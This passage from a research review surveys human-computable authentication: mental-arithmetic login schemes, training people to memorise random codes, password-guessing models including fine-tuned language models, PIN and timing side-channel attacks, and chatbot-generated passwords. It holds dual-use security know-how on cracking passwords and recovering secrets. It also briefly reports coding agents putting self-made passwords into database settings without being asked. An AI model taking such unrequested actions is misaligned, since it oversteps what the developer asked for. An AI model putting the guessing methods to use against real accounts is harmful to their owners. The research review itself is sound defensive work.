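The 11-minute estimate for Protocol 1 is weak support for this conclusion. It assumes yes-or-no answers, but users at the Coke machine answered with decimal digits and needed only seven rounds. If decimal sums take as long as Yan and colleagues assume for Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang's protocol, a seven-round login would take a little over six minutes. But a yes-or-no version would need more than 20 rounds to allow for the deliberate errors, so it would take longer than 11 minutes.

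The method may also underestimate how much practice helps. Yan and colleagues found no experimental data on free recall from a set as large as 15 items, so they used the formula for cued recall as a cautious substitute. For 100 pictures, that formula gives nearly eight seconds per lookup, or 40 seconds for the five lookups in one of Blocki's challenges. Blocki himself took 7.5 seconds for the whole challenge, including the additions. At that speed, a six-round login would take 45 seconds, faster than any scheme in the table. If the conjecture about the picture scheme holds for 100 pictures, the secret would last for more than 150 such logins. The result is encouraging, but it depends on an unproven conjecture and on the speed of one of the scheme's inventors.

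Even 45 seconds is slow compared with an ordinary password, which takes about five seconds to enter according to *Usability Comparison of Over-the-Shoulder Attack Resistant Authentication Schemes* (Cain and Still, 2018). In that study, 20 students tried a password and four graphical schemes designed to defeat onlookers, including a simplified Convex Hull Click with three icons and a single click. Some of the schemes were fast enough to be acceptable, but error rates were high and the password was the easiest to learn. In a follow-up, people still remembered their graphical secrets after three weeks. The graphical schemes also resisted people looking over a user's shoulder, but this is a much weaker test than resisting a computer that analyses recorded logins.

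The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Yan and colleagues drew, namely that the secure schemes they compared are too slow for everyday logins. A traveller without a device might still accept a minute or more of arithmetic in an emergency. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted device can be lost or stolen, which is the situation Hopper and Blum had in mind.

### Teaching people a random secret

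Security engineers have often assumed that people cannot memorise strong random secrets. Bonneau and Schechter tested this assumption in *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory*. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers for what appeared to be a study of attention, and taught them a random code without telling them that learning it was the study's purpose. The workers had to log in to a website 90 times within 15 days and play a one-minute game each time.

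At each login, the workers entered their own password and then a security code displayed on the screen. The code began as four random letters or two random words. With each login, the website waited a third of a second longer before displaying the code, up to ten seconds, so workers could save time by typing it from memory. Once a worker had done this three times in a row, the website added a second part of the same length, and later a third. The complete code had 12 letters or six words, either of which amounts to 56 bits.

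Of the 133 workers who were given codes and whose results counted towards completion, 126 eventually typed the entire code from memory. The median worker needed 36 logins. Learning added a median of 6.9 seconds to each login, or less than 12 minutes over the whole study. Bonneau and Schechter then asked the workers to recall their codes without any help:

| | Letters | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
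| Recalled the code at least 3 days after the study | 46 of 56 | 52 of 56 | 98 of 112 (88%) |
| Recalled it again at least 14 days later | 29 of 52 | 32 of 52 | 61 of 104 (59%) |

Only 21% of the workers reported storing their codes, and those who did were no better at recalling them, so the result is stronger evidence about memory than the success rates in Samadi and colleagues' trial. But it still leaves out people who quit. Of the 182 workers who returned after signing up and were assigned codes, 54% recalled them in the first follow-up.

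Some of the others may have found the codes a nuisance. Twenty-one of them quit after two or three games, while nobody in a comparison group without codes quit that early. The overall difference in completion rates was small enough to be due to chance. Four workers who finished said they had waited for the code to appear so that the website would not give them more to learn.

The secret in the Coke machine trial had about 74 bits, so 56 bits is not far from what some human-computable schemes require. Similar training might therefore help people memorise those secrets, though the drop from 88% to 59% suggests that they would have to keep using them to remember them. But Bonneau and Schechter's workers only had to type their codes. To resist an observer, they would also have to calculate with the secret, and their trial did not test whether they could do that quickly or accurately.

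### Fewer rounds with handwriting

BehavioCog, the emoji scheme described earlier, also checks the user's handwriting, so it needs fewer rounds of mental arithmetic. The user writes each answer as a word, such as "bmwz" or "quak", whose letters people tend to write differently. A stranger has about a 26% chance of guessing the answer and, in Chauhan and colleagues' tests, about a 5% chance of imitating the handwriting, which gives a 1.3% chance of passing a round. Two rounds protect against guessing nearly as well as a four-digit PIN, whereas the arithmetic alone would take about seven.

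Handwriting adds a check on the person, but it protects against a narrower adversary than the one in Matsumoto and Imai's original problem. Chauhan and colleagues assume that the attacker watches a video and then imitates the user by hand. They do not consider malicious software on the phone that records the user's touches.

The trial had 30 participants, divided equally into three groups with different amounts of training. The group with the most training took 18.7 seconds per round on the first day, the basis for the paper's claim that a two-round login takes less than 38 seconds. A week later, the same group took 22 seconds per round.

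| Training | Successful attempts, first day | Successful attempts, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 38% | 27% |
| Intermediate | 50% | 23% |
| Most | 85% | 50% |

These figures may overstate how often a full login would succeed. Chauhan and colleagues treat each attempt as a single round when they calculate the probability of passing by chance. If the figures do measure single rounds, even the best-trained group would complete a two-round login only about 72% of the time on the first day and 25% of the time a week later.

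Most of the failures a week later came from wrong answers, not from the handwriting check. Chauhan and colleagues retrained the best group by showing them each of their 14 emojis for ten seconds, followed by a short pause. They then answered correctly 94% of the time, and 86% after another week. This test did not include handwriting.

Arithmetic does not appear to have caused the remaining errors. Participants made 13 errors when they only had to pick out their emojis and 11 when they also had to add the numbers. On average, they could also pick more than 13 of their 14 emojis out of the full set of 180. Chauhan and colleagues think participants were mistaking other emojis for their own, since each challenge showed only some of the secret ones. They suggest a smaller secret to reduce the errors, but they estimate that a secret of five emojis out of 60 would last for only about five two-round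 logins.

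## What leaked passwords show about the secrets people choose

Bonneau and Schechter's workers learned random codes from a website. Most people choose their own passwords, and a predicting adversary can exploit the habits behind those choices. Researchers can measure how predictable the choices are because criminals have stolen and published billions of real passwords.

### Counting accounts within a guess budget

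Researchers usually divide a leaked collection in two. They fit a statistical model to one part and keep the other for testing. Many models estimate a password's probability one character at a time. For the password bear03, the estimate is

P(bear03) = P(b) × P(e | b) × P(a | be) × … × P(end | bear03),

where P(e | b) is the probability that the next character after b is e. The password with the highest probability becomes the first guess, the next highest becomes the second, and so on. An account's guess number is the position of its real password in this list. Adjei and Vargas Martin (2026), in *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, define the success rate for a budget of B guesses as the share of test users whose guess number is at most B.

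If the adversary knows a user's name or an old password, the model uses that information to make a separate list for that user. Researchers find people's passwords on two sites by matching the email addresses in two leaks.

Many studies report success within 100 guesses, the number of consecutive failures that NIST allows. NIST chose this limit to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses succeed once in 10,000 times. An adversary may get more than 100 guesses over time, because NIST recommends that verifiers reset the count of failures whenever the owner logs in. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) also cites a measurement in which ten of the most popular websites allowed between 120 and 1,440 attempts a day. Results for 1,000 guesses are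 therefore also relevant to online guessing.

### Guessing from personal details or another password

Attempts to model people's habits go back to 1979, when Morris and Thompson guessed passwords by altering dictionary words. According to *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026), later researchers used statistics on neighbouring characters, then templates such as a word followed by digits, and then, from 2017, neural networks.

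In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) adapted large language models such as Llama and Mistral to guess passwords. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. One version of their system, PassLLM, learns how people build passwords from personal details such as names and birthdays. Given a user's details, it guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the test, a relative improvement of 15% to 46% over the best earlier method.

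Li and Wang's system, KNNGuess, guesses a person's password from one they used on another site. It learns three habits. Some people make a small edit, such as changing Shark0301 to shark03. Others switch to a popular password. A third group keeps the pattern but changes the word, for example from Shark0301 to Bear03. For this third habit, KNNGuess stores examples of how other people changed their passwords and looks up the most similar ones as it generates each character of a guess.

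Li and Wang tested KNNGuess on pairs of leaked passwords:

| Guesses | Ordinary users, passwords differ | Ordinary users, all pairs | Security-minded users, passwords differ | Security-minded users, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.72% | 42.98% | 5.91% | 22.95% |
| 100 | 25.40% | 47.10% | 10.26% | 26.61% |
| 1,000 | 30.62% | 50.72% | 15.89% | 31.24% |

The "all pairs" columns are higher because they include people who used exactly the same password on both sites. On average, about 29% of the ordinary users and 18% of the security-minded users did so, and the first guess opens their accounts. Exact reuse therefore puts a person whose old password has leaked at greater risk than anything the model learns about edits.

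At least online, the same adversary is very dangerous to some people and almost harmless to others, which an average guess number would hide. Among ordinary users with two different passwords, the first ten guesses succeeded against about one in five. The next 990 succeeded against another one in nine, and about seven in ten users withstood all 1,000.

The comparison between ordinary and security-minded users is less certain. Li and Wang treated customers of 000Webhost, a web-hosting company, as security-minded because most are web administrators, but did not measure anyone's attitude to security. One of the three tests in this group also included users of MathWay, an education site. The groups also differ in language, since five of the seven tests on ordinary users involved Chinese sites, while all the tests on security-minded users involved English ones. The gap between 25.40% and 10.26%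 may reflect these differences as well as people's care with passwords.

KNNGuess improved only slightly on earlier systems. On the same tests, the best of these, from 2023, cracked 23.46% of ordinary users' passwords and 9.67% of security-minded users' passwords within 100 guesses. Most of KNNGuess's success also seems to come from familiar habits. Of the roughly 35,000 passwords it guessed, 6,370 were popular ones and only 636 kept the old password's pattern but changed the word, which suggests that small edits account for most of the rest.

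An adversary can also combine several kinds of information. *MDIGuess* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on old passwords, personal details and general leaks. The model guessed 35.14% of passwords within 1,000 attempts, averaged over eight tests, a relative improvement of about 44% over four earlier methods. This does not show that it is better than KNNGuess or PassLLM, which were tested on different users and sites. *MAYA* (2025) describes a similar problem with generative password models, which developers test in such different ways that results are hard to compare across papers.

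### Guessing without knowing the user

An adversary who knows nothing about a user has to try the same list of guesses on everybody. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took GPT-2, a small language model already trained on web text, and trained it further on about 9.5 million passwords from the RockYou leak. The resulting model matched 22.53% of 2.4 million other RockYou passwords with 100 million guesses. With 100,000 guesses it matched 0.085%, slightly less than Hashcat, a program that applies handwritten rules to dictionary words.

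These percentages are shares of distinct test passwords, not of accounts that an adversary could open. Anand and colleagues counted each password once, so a hundred guesses could match at most 100 of the 2.4 million test passwords, or 0.004%, however good the model was. They also removed every test password that occurred in the training data, which excludes the most popular ones. The results are therefore more informative about offline guessing, where an adversary can easily make 100 million attempts.

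An earlier model, PassGPT, was trained only on passwords and matched 19.37% with the same number of guesses. Anand and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-2's knowledge of ordinary language. This may be right, but PassGPT+ is also larger than PassGPT and was trained for three passes through the data instead of one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge.

Knowledge of ordinary language may not be enough by itself to guess passwords. In *When Intelligence Fails* (2025), Rehman, Shah and colleagues gave three small language models the names, birth dates, hobbies and other details of 20,000 invented users. They asked for ten likely passwords per user without first training the models on passwords. The best model, TinyLlama, matched 1.34% of the passwords, and only when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation. Conventional methods did much better,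 though the paper gives two figures for its rule-based method, 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text.

This is good evidence that a small, general-purpose model guesses passwords poorly when simply asked for guesses, but it doesn't show that people's passwords are safe from language models. The users and their passwords were both artificial, so the experiment did not test real people's choices, and the conventional methods may have done well because their rules resembled those that produced the passwords. Rehman and colleagues also did not test a large model or tune the small ones. They suggest that the models failed because they had not learned from real passwords, which fits PassLLM's much higher success rates after training on them.

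### PINs and partial knowledge

NIST allows only ten consecutive wrong attempts at a PIN that unlocks a trusted device. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but the PINs people choose are much easier to guess. In *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, Zou, Wang and Duan trained a neural network on half of the 204,432 four-digit PINs that an iPhone app had collected in 2011, then tested it on the other half. Its first ten guesses included the right PIN for about 14% of users.

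They then supposed that the adversary knew which digits were in the PIN but not their order, as it might from finger marks on a keypad. Success within ten guesses rose to 35%. Most of this increase would occur even if PINs were random, because four different digits have only 24 possible orders, so ten guesses would succeed 42% of the time. If only three different digits have left marks, one of them appears twice and there are 36 possibilities. Over all random PINs, an adversary who knew the digits would succeed about 38% of the time. The 35% is therefore probably an underestimate for PINs that people choose, since a model that also used people's habits should do better than 38%.

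Choosing a PIN at random protects it very well against an adversary who knows nothing about it, but much less once part of it has leaked. The same is true of schemes in which each observed response reveals a few digits or pictures.

Partial knowledge also helps an adversary guess longer passwords. When the model had a user's personal details, adding the password's length and one of its characters generally doubled its success rate within ten guesses. The resulting rate was between 7% and 29%, depending on the site. With another of the user's passwords instead of personal details, the range was 33% to 73%. An adversary could learn the length or a character by looking over the user's shoulder or recording the sound of the keyboard. Because observation and prediction reinforce each other, an estimate of security that considers only one of them can be too optimistic.

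### Security questions

When people forgot a password, many websites used to ask for their first pet's name or their mother's maiden name. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) studied Google users' answers to such questions and found them far easier to guess than user-chosen passwords. A single guess of "pizza" had a 19.7% chance of matching an English-speaking user's favourite food, according to Boing Boing's *Secret security questions deemed insecure* (2015). With ten guesses, an adversary would have had a 39% chance of naming a Korean speaker's city of birth and a 43% chance of naming their favourite food, according to Softpedia's *Google Finds Security Questions Are Not Sufficiently Reliable Or Secure*.

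Some of the answers were even more predictable than the facts they were supposed to record. For instance, Bonneau and colleagues found that surname answers were less secure than the spread of surnames in the population would suggest. A significant cause was that users often gave untrue answers. People who make up answers apparently tend to make up the same ones, so trying to be less predictable can have the opposite effect.

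NIST now forbids verifiers from asking people for this kind of information when they choose a password. Someone who builds a memorised key from favourite things will probably use the same facts.

### Passwords written by chatbots

People who distrust their own choices might ask a chatbot for a password. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for one in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. Password-strength calculators rated that password at around 100 bits because it has 16 characters and mixes letters, digits and symbols. But if the model really gives that password 36% of the time, the min-entropy of its answers is only about 1.5 bits, and an adversary who knew that the model had chosen the passwords could open more than a third of the accounts with one guess each.

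The other models Irregular tested repeated passwords less often, but their passwords had clear patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with v, and 41 of the 50 from Gemini 3 Flash began with K or k. A language model favours likely continuations, whereas a secure password generator makes every character equally likely. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely text more common, did not solve the problem. When Irregular requested ten passwords at the highest temperature Claude allows, two were identical.

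Coding agents can avoid the problem by running a proper random generator, but they don't always. Claude Code and Gemini's command-line agent made up a password themselves when the request was changed from "generate a password" to "suggest a password". Agents also put such passwords into database settings when the developer hasn't asked for one. Newer models may use a generator more reliably.

To exploit these patterns, an adversary has to suspect that a password came from a chatbot, and the password itself may provide a clue. The security company GitGuardian built simple statistical models of chatbot passwords. *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords* (2026) reports that these models identified the right chatbot in 55% of cases and the company that made it in 65%.

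Irregular tested only passwords, but chatbots might also give many people similar answers when asked for a random map from letters to digits. Each map would look random to the person memorising it, and neither they nor the verifier could easily tell that many others had received a similar one.

### How far old leaks apply today

Much of this evidence is old. The leaks in Li and Wang's tests date from 2011 to 2021, the RockYou leak from 2009, and the PINs from 2011. Since then, more people use password managers, and password rules have changed. NIST now requires at least 15 characters for a password that is an account's only protection, and tells verifiers to reject common or leaked passwords. Sites that follow these rules would reject many of these old passwords.

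There is some evidence that people's password habits last. Anand and colleagues tested PassGPT+ on passwords from a 2020 leak, excluding any that also appeared in RockYou. Without further training, the model retained 79% of its success rate, matching roughly 18% of the passwords in 100 million guesses. Patterns it had learned from 2009 passwords were therefore still useful 11 years later. The test cannot show whether they remain useful in 2026, or how often people follow them under stricter password rules.

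The collections are also not random samples of the public, because they come from sites that lost their data. Studies of reuse include only people who gave the same email address to two such sites, which excludes anyone who uses a different address for every account. People may also have cared little about some of the accounts, and the leaks do not show whether they chose stronger passwords for their bank. The success rates are therefore better as evidence that many people choose predictable passwords than as estimates of the risk to a typical user today.

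### Choosing one's own key for a mental schema

The proofs for human-computable secrets assume a random key, so they do not cover a key that the user chose. If a user of Blocki and colleagues' picture scheme chose 4 for a dog because it has four legs, or 8 for an octopus, the scheme might still be hard to break, but the proof would not show that. The proofs for Hopper and Blum's protocols also do not apply if a person picks the secret positions from family birthdays.

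Suppose a user chooses three favourite words for the three-word schema, and an adversary who knows the user can narrow each word down to 100 candidates. There are then a million possible keys, or about 20 bits, compared with 86 bits for a random map from 26 letters to digits. Each letter of a response is one of 21 consonants, so it reveals at most 4.4 bits. By the counting bound, five letters could be enough to identify the key, and a single website name can supply them.

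A guess limit gives little protection once an adversary has seen one genuine response, because the adversary can then test all million keys offline. Success rates within 100 guesses therefore understate the danger to a self-chosen key. The results for 100 million guesses better reflect what such an adversary could do, although they are for passwords, not keys for mental schemas.

It is unclear how much security people lose by choosing such keys themselves. The password-guessing studies did not test keys for mental schemas, and neither Samadi and colleagues' trial nor Hopper and Blum's measured how easily an adversary could guess a key that someone had chosen. Until someone measures this, the figure of 100 candidates per word is an assumption.

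A computer can draw the whole key at random, but the user then has to learn it. Adjei and Vargas Martin tried a compromise for ordinary passwords. Their system cuts a person's details into four-character pieces, joins three pieces at random, and inserts a random digit and symbol at random positions. The user picks one of 20 such passwords. This choice could make any particular password at most 20 times more likely, a loss of at most 4.3 bits, even if everyone's preferences were perfectly predictable.

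In a trial that 60 people completed, participants remembered these passwords better than completely random ones. But Adjei and Vargas Martin also simulated an adversary who knew both the method and the user's details, and who listed at most 50,000 candidates for each user. The lists included the real passwords of 70 of the 200 test users. Most of the user records were synthetic, so the rate for real people could differ, but the random draw left far fewer possibilities than one would expect from a 14-character password.

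## Experiments on human randomness and models of individual behaviour

A computer can draw a person's secret at random, but some schemes also need the person to make random choices at every login. Hopper and Blum's users must decide when to give a wrong answer, and BehavioCog's users must make up an answer whenever none of their emojis is on the screen. Psychologists have long studied how well people make random choices, and Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people fall into predictable patterns.

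### Coin flips and digits

In a common experiment, people invent coin flips. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), workers on Mechanical Turk had to "mimic a coin" by entering a string of eight heads or tails without flipping a real one. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes a version in which 101 people each produced 25 such strings. The experimenters told participants that their payment depended on a program failing to recognise the flips as human.

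*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) reviews the findings of such studies. People switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, while a fair coin switches half the time. They produce too few long runs, and their totals of heads and tails are too close to equal. The first flip is the easiest to guess, since more than 80% of invented sequences begin with heads. The share was 87% when the instructions mentioned heads first and 67% when they mentioned tails first.

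Later flips in an invented string are only slightly predictable. Researchers score a forecast by the square of the difference between the probability it gave for heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For the last of eight invented flips, the best achievable score is slightly above 0.24. A forecaster who knew only that people switch 60% of the time would score 0.24 on flips that followed that rule, so more elaborate theories of human randomness have little left to explain in such short strings. However, the experimenters removed anyone who repeated a string in more than five rounds, which probably excluded some of the most predictable people.

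Longer sequences give a predictor more data to learn from. In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020), 34 volunteers each produced 1,000 bits, and a trained program predicted the next bit correctly about 64% of the time. The program simulated quantum circuits, but ordinary statistical methods appeared to do just as well. At 64% per bit, an adversary would guess 20 bits in a row about once in 7,500 attempts, compared with about once in a million for a fair coin.

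People cannot easily correct these habits by checking their own work. According to *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997), people also judge sequences with too many switches to be the most random. A person who revises a sequence until it looks random may therefore make it less random.

Invented digits have similar problems. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, quotes figures from an earlier study of 37 people who dictated digits from 0 to 9 for as long as they liked:

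| Next digit | People | Random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 7.6% | 10% |
| One higher | 15.4% | 9% |
| One lower | 16.9% | 9% |

Assuming the habit is equally strong for every digit, an adversary who hears one of these people say 5 and guesses that 4 will come next will be right nearly 19% of the time. *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (2024) reviews ten such departures from randomness. Possible explanations include limited memory and difficulty staying focused on the task.

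### Schemes that depend on the user's random choices

The security proof for Hopper and Blum's Protocol 1 assumes that each round has the same chance of a deliberate error, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Someone who avoids long runs will probably space the errors too evenly. Blocki and colleagues raise the possibility that learning parity with noise, the hard problem behind the protocol, becomes easy when a person supplies the noise.

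An extreme habit shows how this could happen. Suppose a login has seven yes-or-no rounds, the verifier tolerates one mistake, and the user always makes exactly one. An observer can't tell which answer is wrong, but the error always changes the sum of the seven answers modulo 2 by 1, so the observer can correct the sum. Each login then provides one error-free equation, and Gaussian elimination can find a 1,000-bit secret after about 1,000 logins. This does not work for the decimal version, because the value of the wrong digit is unpredictable.

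Milder habits do not necessarily break the protocol. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) proves that the problem remains hard when the errors within small batches of answers depend weakly on one another, provided that it is hard with independent errors. The coin-flip experiments do not establish whether real users' errors are that close to independent, because participants had to produce two equally likely outcomes, whereas users of Protocol 1 must make an occasional error during mental arithmetic.

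BehavioCog has a similar weakness, which a simpler habit would expose. In about 7% of rounds, none of the user's emojis appears, and the verifier accepts any answer. With nothing to add, a user might naturally answer 0, which would never cause a failed login. Chauhan and colleagues calculate that an observer needs about 900 responses to find the secret by elimination if the answers in these rounds are random. If the user always answers 0 in them, about 180 responses are enough. The observer could also exploit the surplus of zeros with a statistical attack.

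Wiese and Roth (2015) recommend in *Pitfalls of Shoulder Surfing Studies* that designers remove all choices from the user's input, because people are poor sources of randomness. Blocki and colleagues' picture scheme already does this, since each challenge has one correct response.

### Leaks from timing and eye movements

A user who makes no choices can still reveal information through their behaviour, sometimes obviously. Wiese and Roth mention users of Undercover, the scheme with a hidden signal, who did not fully cover the signal with their hand or gave information away by talking. In a trial of another scheme, two people pointed at the number they wanted to enter.

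An observer can detect other leaks only by comparing many logins. One of the two groups that broke Undercover found both the flaw in its challenges and an unevenness in how users responded to them. An observer could use either weakness to recover the secret with high probability after about ten logins, and the group checked both attacks against login records from 28 people.

Weinshall's picture panel also encourages uneven behaviour, because the user always starts in the same corner and some paths are longer than others. Perković, Bugarić and Čagalj's *Optimizing Decision Tree Attack on CAS Scheme* uses the resulting differences in response time to improve a known statistical attack on the scheme.

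Mod10, a patented way of entering a PIN, shows how timing can break an otherwise perfectly secure scheme. For each digit of the PIN, the user receives a random digit through a hidden channel, adds the two modulo 10 and enters the result. The random digit works as a one-time pad, so if an observer sees the user enter 3, the PIN digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, no matter how many earlier logins the observer has seen.

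But people take longer over sums that pass ten. If the sum did not pass ten, the PIN digit can be no larger than the response, so it is between 0 and 3; otherwise it is between 4 and 9. If an observer can tell from timing which case occurred with 90% accuracy, and judges that the sum did not pass ten, the probability that the PIN digit is between 0 and 3 rises from 40% to 86%. Further logins with different random digits narrow the range.

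*Timing Attacks on Cognitive Authentication Schemes* (Čagalj, Perković and Bugarić, 2015) tested a timing attack on Mod10 with 58 participants and reported that it worked. *Exploiting Behavioral Side-Channels in Observation Resilient Cognitive Authentication Schemes* (Zhao, Asghar and colleagues, 2020) simulated an attacker who misjudged 10% of the sums, and the attacker found a four-digit PIN after 36 rounds on average.

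Čagalj and colleagues also analysed Hopper and Blum's protocol, but tested only Mod10 with users. Hopper and Blum's protocol might leak information through response times, because each extra item takes time to count and a slow answer could indicate that more of the secret positions contain a 1.

Zhao and colleagues studied BehavioCog's arithmetic in more detail. Eleven postgraduate students solved challenges while wearing eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers tested whether a program could tell when the sum had reached 5 and the user had to reduce it modulo 5. This can help an observer a great deal, because if the response is 0 and the user did not reduce the sum, none of the emojis marked 1 to 4 on that screen belongs to the secret.

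The total time taken was enough for a partial answer. From 64 rounds, the program recognised all 14 in which the user had reduced the sum, but it also wrongly flagged 31 of the other 50. Zhao and colleagues then simulated an attack in which the observer's information was equally unreliable:

| Scheme | Rounds needed for elimination | Rounds with timing | Rounds with timing and exact eye position |
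|---|---|---|---|
| BehavioCog | 900 | 435 | 412 |
| FoxTail (same final step as SecHCI) | 16,290 | 618 | 589 |
| Hopper and Blum, yes-or-no answers | no efficient attack known | 1,415 | 1,346 |

The figures for BehavioCog are the best supported, because the students solved only its challenges. The simulations of FoxTail and of Hopper and Blum's protocol assume that timing would be just as informative. Fourteen rounds are too few to show that the program would always recognise a reduced sum. Zhao and colleagues also chose the program that did best on those same 64 rounds, and they acknowledge that they had too little data to attack a real user's secret directly.

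A verifier could hide the timing by making everyone wait before answering. But when Zhao and colleagues withheld the total time, a measure of how steadily the user looked at items worked just as well. Čagalj and colleagues found that their countermeasures made logins noticeably longer, and the schemes that best resist observation are already slow.

### Predicting a person and recovering a random secret

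Claims that a model can predict people may be about the average person or a particular one. The average person alternates too often when trying to be random and adds more slowly when the sum passes ten, so an adversary can exploit these habits against a stranger. *When Human cognitive modeling meets PINs* (2018) applies the same idea to the delays between keystrokes during PIN entry, using a model that does not depend on the user.

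Research on how people behave on average is getting faster. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents studied which coin-flip sequences people judge to be random. In three independent runs, the agents started with four existing psychological theories and repeatedly designed experiments to test and improve their models. The models describe how people judge sequences, so better ones would not necessarily predict what a particular person will do at a login.

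Having a sample of a person's behaviour makes that person easier to predict. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, asked 20 people to produce two sequences of 300 digits each. A model predicted a person's digits more accurately when it was trained on that person's digits than on someone else's.

In a larger study, *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) found that these habits are personal. They had participants say digits from 1 to 9 in time with a metronome, one per second. After 300 digits, participants took a 40-minute break and then produced 300 more. The researchers compared how often patterns of up to six digits appeared in each sequence, allowing for small variations such as 3-4-2-1 instead of 4-3-2-1.

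The study analysed sequences from 115 people. Two sequences from the same person were more alike than two from different people in 96.5% of comparisons, a measure known as the area under the curve, or AUC. People's preferences for single digits alone gave an AUC of 91.8%, although the instructions asked for every digit equally often. Twenty people came back after a week, and their habits were still about as recognisable.

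An AUC of 96.5% is impressive for 300 digits, but it isn't enough to pick one person out of a crowd. If an adversary compared an unknown sequence with samples from all 115 people, on average about four wrong people would seem a closer match than the right one. The study also tested recognition, which is easier than predicting the next digit.

Personal details did not help predict people's sequences. The digits of people's birthdays were no more or less common in their own sequences than in other people's. The same was true of telephone numbers and postal codes, although the researchers had those for only 20 people. Passwords, by contrast, are much easier to guess using names and birthdays. An adversary apparently needs a record of someone's earlier choices to exploit their habits of random choice.

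Neither kind of prediction reveals a secret that a computer or a die has drawn at random. Write s for the secret and b for everything the adversary knows about the person's habits. Since the draw did not depend on the person,

Pr(s | b) = Pr(s).

An adversary with a perfect model of the user would still have to choose among all 10¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning digits to 100 pictures. The situation changes once the adversary has watched some logins. If t stands for the challenges, responses and timings, then

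Pr(s | b, t) ∝ Pr(s) × Pr(t | s, b).

Knowing the person now helps, but only in interpreting what the logins leak. Someone who knows how long a particular user takes over easy and hard sums can judge more accurately whether a sum passed ten. If the responses and timings carried no information about the secret, the last factor would be the same for every s, and the model of the user would again be useless.

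The prediction rates for coin flips and digits do not carry over to mentally computed responses, because the participants in those experiments had no secret to calculate with. Zhao and colleagues' students had one, but the program predicted whether they had reduced a sum, not their next response. A correct response depends on the secret and the challenge, and habits affect only mistakes, timing and any choices the scheme leaves open.

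### Human bias as evidence of being human

A verifier might use the regular biases in people's choices to check that a human is present. Language models have biases too. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests, over 94% of the models' coin-flip sequences began with heads, and most models switched between heads and tails even more often than people do. In Harrison's test, ChatGPT-3.5 repeated a digit only 0.1% of the time, compared with 7.6% for people, but it counted up or down less often than people did. These models are several generations old, so the particular figures are weak evidence about current ones.

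In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) also tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They gave 11 questions from research on cognitive biases to people recruited online, and kept the answers of 914. One question asked for the next colour on a roulette wheel after four blues in a row. It tests the belief that luck corrects itself, which also leads people to switch too often between heads and tails. Another asked how many committees of two a group of ten people can form. The correct answer is 45, but the test does not reward correct answers. Instead, a standard classifier learns which combinations of answers are typical of people.

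To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Dgani and colleagues left out one model at a time during training. The average AUC was 0.993, and it stayed the same with only the three most informative questions. The classifier also scored 0.983 against a system designed to impersonate survey respondents.

That system's designer built it to pass as human in surveys generally, so the result does not cover an adversary who tunes a model to these questions. Such an adversary would know the wording, which is now public, and would have to imitate human answers to only three questions. The human answers also came from one recruitment website, and the classifier might perform differently on other groups of people.

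This test works because people give similar answers, so even a perfect version would not identify anyone. A login has to distinguish the account's owner from everyone else, and an impostor who answered these questions honestly would pass. Schulz and colleagues' number sequences distinguish individuals to some extent, but a verifier that relied on them would have to accept many impostors or reject many genuine users, and an observer could record the same habits.

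*Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) separates identity from humanity in the opposite way. Its system sends each account fresh challenges at regular intervals, with a strict deadline and a link to that account's own credential. This is meant to make it expensive for one operator to keep thousands of accounts active, since every account has to keep answering. The three AI models tested answered 97% to 100% of the challenges correctly, which would make the challenges useless as a test of humanity but is acceptable here because the system does not try to tell humans from machines. Only the credential ties answers to a particular account, so anyone who persuades the owner to hand it over can answer in the owner's place.

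## Experiments and incidents in which people are persuaded to help the adversary

A credential identifies an account's owner only while the owner controls it. A persuading adversary gets around that control by communicating with the owner. The owner might reveal the secret, answer a genuine challenge the adversary relays, or mention facts that make the secret easier to guess.

| What the person gives | What the adversary gains | Does a random secret help? |
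|---|---|---|
| The secret | Every login until the secret changes | No |
| Responses to relayed challenges | One login and one more transcript | No |
| Personal facts | A shorter list of likely secrets | Yes, because the facts have no connection with it |

### Why a relay works

Suppose the bank customer with three secret positions is on a page that looks like the bank's but belongs to an adversary. The adversary starts a login at the real bank, which sends the challenge 4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5. The false page shows the customer the same digits. The customer adds the digits at positions 2, 5 and 9 and types the last digit of the sum, 1, which the adversary sends to the bank. After six rounds like this, the bank lets the adversary in.

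The adversary did not have to guess a digit or solve an equation, because the customer did all the mental work. The chance that a relay succeeds is

Pr(the person goes along) × Pr(the person answers correctly).

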